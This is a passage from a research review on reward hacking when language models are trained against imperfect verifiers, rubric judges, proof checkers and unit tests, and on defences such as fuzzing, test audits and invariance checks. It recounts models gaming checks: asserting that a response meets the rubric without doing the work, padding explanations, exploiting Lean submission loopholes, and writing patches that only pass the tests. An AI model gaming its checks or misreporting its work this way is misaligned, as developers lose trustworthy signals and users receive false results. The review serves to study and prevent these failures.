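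The two constants suggest that optimistic errors are 2.3 times as harmful, but this ratio depends heavily on u. Sufficiency and 15% noise have similar selection errors and caused similar losses. The optimistic constant is higher because the sufficiency runs reached that loss with signals in only about 60% of their steps. Fitting the same 13 runs without u reverses the order, with constants of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. The reversal is largely due to the outcome-only run, but a conclusion that depends this much on one run and one modelling choice needs support from other experiments.

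### How far selection error can predict harm

Arunkumar and colleagues present selection error as an answer to Egashira and colleagues, who found that a checker's error rate did not predict the outcome of training. For pass-or-fail rewards, however, the two measures contain the same information. Let p be the false-positive rate and n the false-negative rate. When the checker compares a correct response with a wrong one, it gets the order backwards with probability np, and it ties with probability (1 − n)p + n(1 − p). Counting ties as half gives

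s = np + ½[(1 − n)p + n(1 − p)] = (p + n)/2 = (1 − J)/2

Selection error therefore misses the same problems as J. It must have fallen when Egashira and colleagues narrowed their arithmetic checker's tolerance to one side, yet training went worse. In the example where 1% of wrong responses contain "python", selection error is only 0.005. The audit of access explanations could detect the weakness of the sufficiency reward because the researchers expected padding and included padded explanations in the test set. An exploit that nobody thought to include would not raise the selection error.

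The sign of the gap also depends on the test texts. The language-model judge was pessimistic on the templates, with a gap of −0.067, but optimistic on the policy's own explanations at the start of training, scoring them 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731. Because of the optimistic result, the researchers informally expected the judge to cause reward hacking, but it did not. The prediction from the templates was right, but a single run cannot establish which texts generally give better predictions.

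A larger experiment with learned reward models also suggests caution about using selection error to predict how much training will help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models. They measured each reward model's ranking accuracy, the share of cases where it scores the preferred response highest, which is roughly the opposite of selection error. The correlation between ranking accuracy and improvement from training was below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

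One reason is that not all wrong rankings cause harm. If a policy seldom writes the best response but often writes a mediocre one, training can get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. Shang and colleagues simulated a case in which the best response was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response at −1 made the policy reach the best one sooner. A wrong ranking also tends to be harmless when the overrated response still scores below the policy's average, because training then discourages it. Ignoring such errors usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

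### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program in different software and repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. They varied the initial fine-tuning, the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the random seed. They recorded predictions before the runs.

Training on sufficiency again gave a lower true reward and more cited features than training on the exact reward in all ten comparisons. The difference in true reward was more than twice its standard error in seven of them. The other patterns also recurred in the two sets of runs that included every type of error. These runs support the claim about optimistic verifiers better than the original ones do. Recall only and 15% noise have almost the same selection error, but in these runs recall only lowered the true reward by 0.122 and the noise lowered it by 0.018.

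The size of the harm did not replicate. The loss from sufficiency was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new runs, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. For the first new set of runs, the formula had predicted a loss of 0.311 for sufficiency and 0.389 for outcome only. The observed losses were 0.084 and 0.033, so the formula overestimated both losses and was wrong about which would be larger.

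None of the explanations the researchers tested accounts for the difference. The loss from sufficiency was 0.084 with 1.3 million trainable parameters and 0.083 with 7.3 million. Changing the numerical precision did not restore the loss to its original size either. The researchers conclude that padding does harm only once the model is competent, because longer initial fine-tuning raised the loss for Phi-3.5-mini from 0.017 to 0.087. That increase is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

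A second seed also showed that a starved run can do harm. The outcome-only reward caused a loss of 0.019 in one run and 0.094 in the other. The larger loss matched the loss from sufficiency with the same seed. The verifier gave nearly full marks throughout, so its scores would not have revealed the harm.

### Padding that the total score hides

Arunkumar and colleagues also converted 14 public access policies into programs with exact lists of reasons. They tested the original models on 80 requests under five of these policies, without further training.

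| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.728 |
| Trained on the exact reward (two seeds) | 0.754, 0.750 | 0.829, 0.804 | 0.740, 0.745 |
| Trained on sufficiency | 0.702 | 0.965 | 0.779 |

The model that had learned to pad got the highest F1. It cited nearly every feature, which lowers F1 only a little when a policy has few features and most of them matter. If three of four features matter, citing all four gives a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86, which beats the 0.80 for citing only two of the three that matter. The differences in F1 are within the margin of error, but the increase in recall over the original model is not. Developers who looked only at F1 would have seen no problem and might have chosen the padded model.

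Training on the public policies was less informative. Their minimal reasons mostly contain one or two features, and the model already scored 0.759 before training. Even with the exact reward, 85 of the 150 steps gave no signal. None of the flawed verifiers caused a measurable loss.

### Padding without any extraction error

The companion paper shows that a policy can learn to pad even when the verifier identifies every minimal reason correctly. In this version of the task, the model cannot see the access rules, but it can test altered requests and ask whether a set of features is sufficient. It submits its answer as a list, so there is no prose to misread.

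The first reward gave up to 0.25 for recall, 0.25 for sufficiency, 0.15 for precision and 0.20 for an exact minimal reason, plus 0.15 for answering properly. In the email example, listing exactly the three needed features would earn the highest reward, 1.00. Listing eight features that include those three would earn 0.71, but listing two of the three would earn 0.47. A model that is unsure which features matter therefore earns more by listing extra ones. Within 25 steps, the share of exact answers fell from 58% to 33%, and the average surplus grew from 0.5 to 2.0 features. These results come from one run, scored on 24 requests.

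Arunkumar and colleagues then raised the reward for an exact answer to 0.50 and subtracted 0.05 for each surplus feature. With these weights, the padded list would earn 0.16 and the incomplete one at least 0.32. This removed the incentive to pad but did not reliably teach the model to find minimal reasons. On 64 new requests, one run moved from 53% to 56% exact answers, which is within the margin of error, and another fell to 6%.

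### What developers can take from it

The best-supported recommendation in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* is to include precision in any reward for sufficiency or recall, since both rewards led to padding in two implementations. The companion paper adds that precision must have enough weight that padding does not raise the expected reward when the model is uncertain. Developers should also avoid training explanations on outcomes alone.

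Arunkumar and colleagues also recommend measuring selection error before training, and choosing a pessimistic verifier over an optimistic one when no accurate verifier is available. The measurement takes little work once there are test texts with known true rewards, but in most other fields developers would have to label those texts by hand. The preference for pessimism is consistent with Rad and colleagues' finding that false positives often do more damage than false negatives at the same J. However, Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics in which random false negatives did more damage.

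All the models in these experiments had about 4 billion parameters, and an attempt to train an 8-billion-parameter model ran out of memory. The measured losses come from one family of artificial access policies with ten features. The extractor also helps to define the true reward, and the researchers checked the extractor with a language model, not with people.

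## Does a stronger judge or a formal proof checker remove the problem?

A verifier can fail by misapplying its criteria or by correctly applying criteria that omit something important. A stronger verifier makes fewer mistakes of the first kind, but it cannot supply a missing criterion. The judge that accepted "Thought process:" as an answer misapplied a sensible criterion, which was agreement with a reference answer. The sufficiency reward for access explanations was computed by a program without error, but it led to padding because its criterion ignored surplus features.

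Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two failures separately. They trained models to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science, and each question came with its own rubric. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

R = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

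where negative weights count at their absolute size. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely diagnosis, 3 for advising a follow-up visit and −2 for inventing a statistic. A response that names the diagnosis, forgets the follow-up and invents nothing scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. In the training data all weights happened to be positive, so R was the weighted share of criteria met.

### A weak and a strong judge

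The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and others used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, with the same training settings. A reference panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics but did not influence training.

To track how much of the policy's progress was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its responses to 300 test questions every 25 steps. They listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and computed

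exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the judge credits ten equally weighted criteria for the first time and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two members reject does not count as rejected, which keeps the estimate low as long as the panel is right.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong credits, as a share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
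|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

An error share of 10% is less mild than it looks beside an exploitation rate of 39%, because most criteria are unmet at the start. In medicine, the untrained model met roughly 29 of every 100 criteria. If the weak judge misses 7 of those and wrongly credits 10 others, it gives 32 credits, and nearly a third of them are wrong before training begins.

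Part of the later rise could occur without the policy targeting the judge, because once real improvement slows, mistaken credits that come and go between checkpoints make up a larger share of new credits. But this cannot explain why, in medicine, the weak judge's reward kept rising while the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the mistaken share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

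Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about 19% of its gain, although the paper's text gives 25%. The policy trained with the strong judge scored 0.316 at step 450. Training with the weak judge was better than no training, but it stopped helping early, and this was not visible in the judge's own scores.

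The exploitation that remained under the strong judge is harder to interpret. Human experts gave about 3,200 verdicts per subject, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched them as well as the panel members did. All of them scored about 80 out of 100, while the weak judge scored about 75. When the strong judge and the panel disagree, the panel is not clearly right, so some of the apparent exploitation may be the panel's error.

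Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types. One criterion in their data requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. Judges could go wrong on it in these ways:

- **Partial credit for a compound requirement (36.0% of cases).** The response mentions the increase but not the dilution.
- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The response says only that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge infers the rest.
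- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The response says that pregnancy affects the blood, and the judge accepts the right topic in place of the right claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Language models wrote and sorted the descriptions of the errors, so some of that similarity may come from the sorting.

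### What the rubric leaves out

The next comparison was between the final policy from the strong judge's medical run and the untrained model, on 500 questions. When given the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained policy |
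|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that reward a response for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. During training, responses came to satisfy more of the first kind (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

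Suppose an extra paragraph has a 30% chance of earning 5 points for content and a 20% chance of containing an error that loses 4. It adds 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 points on average, so training favours including it. If no criterion covers the error, the average gain is 1.5. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same question and found that those meeting more content criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher, so the policy apparently made more mistakes because it made more claims.

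The judges who rated answers without the rubric were still given criteria. Their instructions included conciseness among the qualities to rate, and told them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained model. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the physicians' rubrics there favoured the trained policy. The lower rating for factual correctness is more worrying than the lower rating for conciseness, since some patients may want a long answer.

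A stronger judge helped here too, though ratings still fell. In medicine, training lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. Giving no credit for vague mentions probably leads the policy to write fewer of them, and responses did grow less under the strong judge. Addressing the remaining decline requires different criteria. Rubrics can target errors directly, as the ones for mathematical derivations did, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with rebalanced rubrics, so the evidence for their explanation is still correlational.

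### A signal for when to stop

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. The policy first writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. In the weak judge's medical run, the panel scored such responses between 0.75 and 0.83, about twice what the policy achieved without seeing the rubric, so they make a good target. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds these same responses with and without the rubric:

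gap = average over tokens of [log P(token, given the question) − log P(token, given the question and the rubric)]

If a token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, it contributes ln 0.25 − ln 0.5 = −0.69. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.4, the contribution shrinks to −0.22. As the gap approaches zero, the policy becomes more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

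In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing in mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the judge's reward was highest at or near the end. Developers could therefore stop training when the gap stops closing, though in these runs they would have gained little. Across three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the one with the highest training reward.

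The gap cannot measure what a rubric omits, because its target is a response written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet the panel rated the resulting policy below the untrained model. Each setting also had only one training run.

### Claiming to meet the rubric

A response can also assert that it satisfies the criteria. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw a policy learn to do this in *OPD Before RL*, which compares two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on rubrics. In the first, the model imitated complete answers by a larger teacher that could see the rubric. In the second, on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own responses and learned to match the next-token probabilities of the teacher, which could again see the rubric.

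Both models then trained on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of responses from the model that had imitated answers and 1.7% from the other. Asked to derive a probability distribution from physics, the first model wrote that it had presented the derivation, stated its answer's supposed length, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." This response contained no derivation but got full marks, while the second model's response, which included actual formulas, got 0.648.

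Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with new instructions to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion. The average score over all responses from the first model fell from 0.830 to 0.422. It fell further to 0.404 when software removed credits whose quotation was missing, was only a heading or merely asked for an answer. A more capable judge was not needed to catch these claims, because the same model could do so when given better instructions and required to quote evidence.

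The second model's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because responses without a flagged phrase kept their original scores. A separate test used GPT-4o-mini to grade every response to a set of held-out questions under similar rules. The 7-billion-parameter versions scored 0.829 after distillation and 0.815 after imitation on that test, so the severe gaming may have affected only some runs or checkpoints. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in the previous study, may also have missed some of the gaming.

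The model may have picked up the habit from the answers it imitated. The teacher was told to maximise its score, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its answers included claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified. Removing that instruction did not solve the problem. In another run, the model learned to write outlines that told the reader to discuss a topic or provide an example, instead of doing so itself. Regrading lowered that run's average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Nobody trained a model against the stricter judge, so it is unknown whether one would learn to supply quotations that look like evidence.

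### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics has a far more exact verifier. In a formal language such as Lean, definitions and inferences follow fixed rules, and a program accepts a proof only if every step obeys them, so a lucky guess or a Miracle Step does not pass. But the program checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and someone first has to translate the question into that statement. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a team of expert mathematicians who needed a month to translate the statement of one key theorem.

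*FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained models to translate problems into Lean. A translation earned a reward of 1 if the Lean compiler confirmed that it was well formed and a language model judged that it meant the same as the original problem, and 0 otherwise. Training on only 859 problems, with no reference translations, raised the share of undergraduate problems that a 7-billion-parameter model translated acceptably on the first attempt from 4.0% to 26.2%.

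Training failed when either check was missing, because the model found an easy way to pass the other. Without the meaning check, it wrote the same trivial statement for every problem, which always compiled but never matched the question. Without the syntax check, it copied the wording of the question into its response. The language model judge accepted the meaning of 74.66% of these responses, but only 0.27% compiled and none passed both checks.

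Mistranslations still get through when both checks are in place. One problem asks for a proof that a certain kind of complex function is constant if its imaginary part is constant. In the translation the paper prints from the run with both checks, the condition on the imaginary part is only that equal values of the function have equal imaginary parts. This is true of every function, so the translation drops the problem's key assumption. A proof checker could check a proof of this statement perfectly without showing anything about the original problem.

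In a manual review of 100 samples, reviewers accepted 38.8% of the trained model's compiled statements, while a language model accepted 50.4%. At least 23% of the statements the language model accepted were therefore wrong by the reviewers' standard. Huang, Jin and colleagues see no evidence of reward hacking, because the gap was similar for an existing translation model, at 25.0% against 37.4%. The reviewers also accepted more statements from the trained model than from the existing one, so the improvement was real. However, a different language model had supplied most of the training rewards, so the test could miss errors that only the training judge makes.

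Repeated attempts make an imperfect meaning check much less reliable. The language model used for evaluation rejected 79.68% of deliberately wrong translations of undergraduate problems. At that rate, if it judged eight wrong translations independently, it would reject all of them about 16% of the time (0.7968⁸). In the other 84% of cases, a developer who kept sampling until something passed would accept a wrong translation.

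### Programs that meet a weak specification

Verified software depends on specifications in the same way. In a language such as Dafny, a developer specifies what a program must do, and a verifier proves that the program does it for every permitted input. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with Dafny specifications, and its average reward on validation problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

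Tan then read the model's solutions to five of these problems. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned zero passed. Another contained a helper function that computed the required answer, and the model's program simply called it. The verifier correctly accepted both programs because they met their specifications. Five problems are too few to estimate how much of the gain came from such shortcuts.

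To remove flawed tasks, Tan had a language model rate each task in a larger collection on its difficulty, how well its specification matched the intended problem, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. A new run on these tasks reached a held-out reward of 0.247 and then fell back to 0.097. The drop from 0.581 does not measure the earlier gaming, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new run used a different output format. A later run produced verified solutions for 31.1% of held-out tasks, but it used a larger model and allowed up to four attempts at each task.

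When a working program already exists, software can test whether a specification is too weak. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. Verification proves that a specification allows everything the program does, but not that it forbids anything else, so a specification that allows every output passes for any program. To catch weak specifications, the researchers ran each program on sample inputs and altered the outputs, producing input-output pairs that the program could never generate. A specification earned 0.5 for compiling and passing verification, plus up to 0.5 more for the share of these pairs it ruled out.

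One weak specification for a program that returns the largest number in a list requires only that, for any non-empty list, the result is no smaller than any number in it. This allows the answer 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. In the paper's example, this specification rules out one of four impossible pairs and earns a reward of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.625. Also requiring the result to be in the list rules out three of the four and raises the reward to 0.875. Both specifications pass the verifier, so a reward for verification alone would be the same for both.

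On a benchmark of longer programs, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way ruled out 24.3% of impossible pairs, up from 18.2% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The share of its outputs that passed verification nearly doubled, to 10.4%. In a test with a smaller model, dropping the verification requirement raised the share of pairs ruled out from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning, because the model had learned to write strict specifications that were often impossible to prove. Even when the reward covers both verification and the pairs ruled out, it measures how well a specification matches the program, not what anyone intended the program to do, so if the program has a bug, the highest-scoring specification describes the buggy behavior.

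### How much a better verifier achieves

These failures don't justify using a weak verifier. The strong rubric judge greatly reduced exploitation, although it costs more to run. Developers can also often close a loophole once they know about it.

The Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, did so in the middle of a training run. The team was training a 560-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean when the model's pass rate rose sharply around step 80. The reward program checked that each proof compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit the definitions and commands around the theorem. The model had learned to use such edits to make invalid proofs pass. The team wrote a stricter check that compares the structure of the whole submission with the original statement, and resumed training from step 80. It then tested a model from each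 version of the run on 1,024 training problems.

| Checks passed | Original reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Stricter check of the whole submission | 27.9% | 48.7% |

About 71% of the proofs that satisfied the original reward were invalid. Closing the loophole raised the number of valid proofs, as counted by the stricter check, from 286 in the run that exploited it to 499 in the repaired run. But these counts depend on that check, which would not reveal a loophole the team had overlooked. A jump in the pass rate exposed the original flaw, and a policy that exploited a loophole more gradually might not attract attention.

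The flaw was in the software that decided what Lean should check, not in Lean's rules for accepting a proof. Such software is usually easier to repair than a language model's judgement. Mistranslated statements are harder to eliminate. The LongCat Team found official benchmark statements that did not match their original problems, and replaced them with its own model's translations. Experts can check the statement of a single important theorem by hand, which takes far less work than checking a long proof. But a training run needs thousands of statements, so the LongCat and FormaRL teams both relied on a language model to compare the meanings of the formal and original statements.

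## Which defences work, and what have they been tested against?

Moya and colleagues proved that nobody can use a verifier's own record to identify the errors it accepted. A defence must therefore bring in outside information, such as a stricter checker, a known correct solution or trusted labels for a few responses, and it can catch only the errors that this information exposes.

### Before training

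Developers can look for flaws in a reward checker before a policy learns to exploit them. One way is fuzzing, a standard software-testing technique that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to reward checkers. Software uses rules to generate faulty responses to a task with a known answer. The checker under test and a stricter checker then score each response. A response that only the checker under test accepts is a candidate exploit. For example, if the right answer is 12, the response "It looks like 12 at first, but the final answer is 15" gets past a checker that takes the first number it finds.

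Ray deliberately put common bugs in checkers for arithmetic, short Python functions, and tool calls, which are instructions to other software that models write in a structured text format called JSON. The checkers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic responses, 56% of the wrong programs and 87% of the wrong tool calls. Ray then repaired the bugs one at a time. In arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the false-positive rate from 83% to 23%, checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the remaining false positives. For programs, the rate fell from 55% to 26% when the checker stopped treating printed text as a result, and to zero when it also ran hidden tests. Ray wrote the bugs, the faulty responses and the repairs, so it is not surprising that the rates reached zero.

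Existing software gives a fairer test. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. Those 10 contained the right value in running text but did not state it as the final answer, so whether accepting them is an error depends on what the designers require. A stricter checker built on the algebra package SymPy accepted none of the 60. Ray presents this as a trade-off, because the stricter checker could read only 76 of the 100 test responses, against 90 for math-verify. But both accepted all 40 correct responses, so the extra strictness had no downside on this small set.

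A simple search also found the planted bugs quickly, hitting an exploit within two queries to the buggy checker in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials. However, it chose from a fixed pool of ready-made responses. Ray did not train a language model, which would have to write the exploit itself. Fuzzing also misses any exploit that its rules don't generate, a weakness it shares with the selection-error audits that Arunkumar and colleagues recommend.

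Developers can sample from the policy to find exploits instead of having to imagine them. Before training a model on the incomplete MBPP tests, Zhang sampled 16 of its solutions to each problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which problems would later give undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of those rewards.

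The count measures exposure rather than damage, and Zhang's runs had hardly any damage to predict. The method also needs a second, better set of tests, and developers who have one could train on it instead. It finds only errors that the untrained model already makes fairly often, so it could easily miss an exploit that starts out rare and spreads.

### Attacking the tests and repairing them

A language model told to cheat can look for rarer errors. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model repairs reported bugs in real Python projects and unit tests check the repair. The attacker wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan counted a patch as an exploit only if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the project's own repair (the gold patch) on at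 least one other input. One exploit applied security settings only to the file names that appeared in the test.

Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8%, averaged over three runs, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Both models saw the first 30 lines of the gold patch, which a policy in training would not see. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 32.0% of the tasks, and 28 of its 91 passing patches were the gold patch itself. Counting every passing patch as an exploit would have treated the acceptance of correct work as a flaw in the tests. A patch that differs from the gold patch can also be a valid repair. If only differences on inputs described in the bug report count, the rates for the two models when shown the gold-patch lines fall to 8.2% and 21.8%.

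Repairing the tests proved harder than exploiting them. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, but 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) rejected the gold patch. Adding those tests to a reward would have replaced false positives with false negatives. In the run that did not filter out tests that reject the gold patch, a language-model judge rated seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites an earlier version of this audit, which relied on the judge and counted 9 of 11 tasks as repaired for $3.60. Rajan's November revision corrects that figure.

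The stricter procedure keeps a new test only if the gold patch passes it and the exploit fails it. Rajan applied it to the data behind an open coding agent. The original tests had accepted 324 wrong repairs, and the procedure produced working tests against 290 of them. Language models labelled the repairs as wrong, and no person checked the labels.

Attacks and fuzzing can find different flaws. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, an agent spent up to an hour attacking each of 61 graders and passed none. Rajan then fuzzed the graders for 40 tasks, using correct outputs corrupted by rule. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full reward when every location was replaced by "not a number".

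Rajan did not train a policy on the repaired tests, so the audit cannot show how much they would improve a model. An audit before training also does not find every problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its training environments in advance, yet merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some of these fixes were for broken tasks, such as problems with no instructions, rather than exploits.

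### In the reward

A checker can also test whether a response still works after a change that should not matter. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) built such an invariance test for the logic benchmark on which models listed labels instead of finding a rule.

Each task describes some trains and says which way they go. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The model should find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". It can instead list each train's direction, as in "train0 goes east, train1 goes west". An ordinary checker tests only whether the response assigns the right direction to each train, so it accepts both.

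The renaming test changes train0 to t1 and train1 to t2, and renames their cars, but leaves the colours alone. The rule still sends t1 east because t1 has a red car. The list fails because it assigns no direction to t1. Helff and colleagues call a response a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails after renaming. The test also catches lists disguised as rules. GPT-5 once wrote a rule that looked general but only checked whether a train had one of several cars identified by name.

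A range of models was given 1,000 tasks of increasing difficulty. OpenAI does not publish its training methods, so the entries for its models in the second column are assumptions.

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 82% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Yes | 80% | 84 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Yes | 68% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Yes | 55% | 0 |
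| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 47% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 39% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 45% | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat | No | 60% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 41% | 0 |

(The percentages average four difficulty levels. The breakdown by level for GPT-5 mini at high effort adds up to 83 shortcuts, one fewer than the stated total.)

None of the eight models without RLVR took a shortcut. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR, but several models with RLVR didn't take any either, and GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of the shortcuts. The comparison between the two OLMo models is more informative, because OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training for longer and started to take shortcuts. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini took 84 more shortcuts but also found about 250 more real solutions. Most shortcuts came on the harder tasks, where the alternative was probably no reward.

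A pair of training runs provides better evidence that the checker is the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary check and the other with the renaming test. In the run rewarded with the ordinary check, the score after renaming levelled off about halfway through while the ordinary score kept climbing, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. The gap stayed near zero in the run rewarded with the renaming test.

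Renaming removes only the shortcuts that depend on names. A model could still list the features of each eastbound train, such as "it has a short red car and a long blue one, or three green cars, or ...". That list would still work after renaming, and only testing it on trains the model had not seen would show that it isn't a general rule. The evidence is also limited to one pair of runs on one benchmark. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and OLMo-3.1, so it is unknown whether the leading models of late 2026 still use this shortcut.

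Each run used 64 H100 processors for about two days, but the renaming test itself needs only a second check of the same response. The test requires a task with arbitrary names, which a biography or a medical answer does not have. For those tasks, developers have instead changed the reward formula, for example by adding a relevance term or by crediting a reasoning path only when the answer is correct.

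### Retraining a judge during development

Once a policy has exploited a judge, developers can use the exploit to train the judge. Gupta and Joshi did this with the pass-or-fail judge that had caused five of ten runs to collapse, mostly into empty responses. They fine-tuned the judge on inputs it had wrongly accepted and repeated the runs. The mean number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses across two datasets recurred. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so much of the drop in the mean came from preventing a few very bad runs.

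A new search still found short inputs that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. A policy that solves more than a third of the problems would get more reward on average from honest attempts than from even the best of these inputs, but on harder problems the inputs could get more. Zhao and colleagues reduced their judge's acceptance of phrases such as "Thought process:" to 0.1% by training it on truncated responses labelled as wrong, but they did not train a policy with that judge.

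### Correcting the policy with trusted labels

Developers who cannot repair a verifier may still be able to check some responses properly. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing their flawed arithmetic checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the perfect checker was used every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy kept writing the trigger word.

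Moya and colleagues use trusted labels more directly. Their method audits some of the accepted responses and pushes down the probability of those that turn out to be wrong. Because all responses share the same parameters, a plain push could also make correct responses less likely. The method therefore removes the part of the push that would change the overall acceptance rate. If g is the direction in which acceptance rises fastest and h is the direction in which the audited errors become more likely fastest, the correction is

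u = −λ (h − (h·g / g·g) g)

where λ sets its strength.

For example, in a two-parameter model with g = (1, 0), h = (0.6, 0.8) and audits that cover every accepted error, ordinary training moves along g. Acceptance rises at a rate of 1, of which 0.6 comes from errors and 0.4 from correct responses. The part of h that doesn't affect acceptance is (0, 0.8), so with λ = 2 the correction is (0, −1.6). With this correction, acceptance still rises at a rate of 1, but accepted errors fall at 0.68 and accepted correct responses rise at 1.68. Subtracting all of 2h instead would make accepted errors fall faster, at 1.40, but accepted correct responses would rise at only 1.20 and total acceptance would fall.

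On the digit-replacement task, 2.2% of responses were correct after training with plain GRPO. With audits of all accepted responses, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a random quarter of them, 95.2% were.

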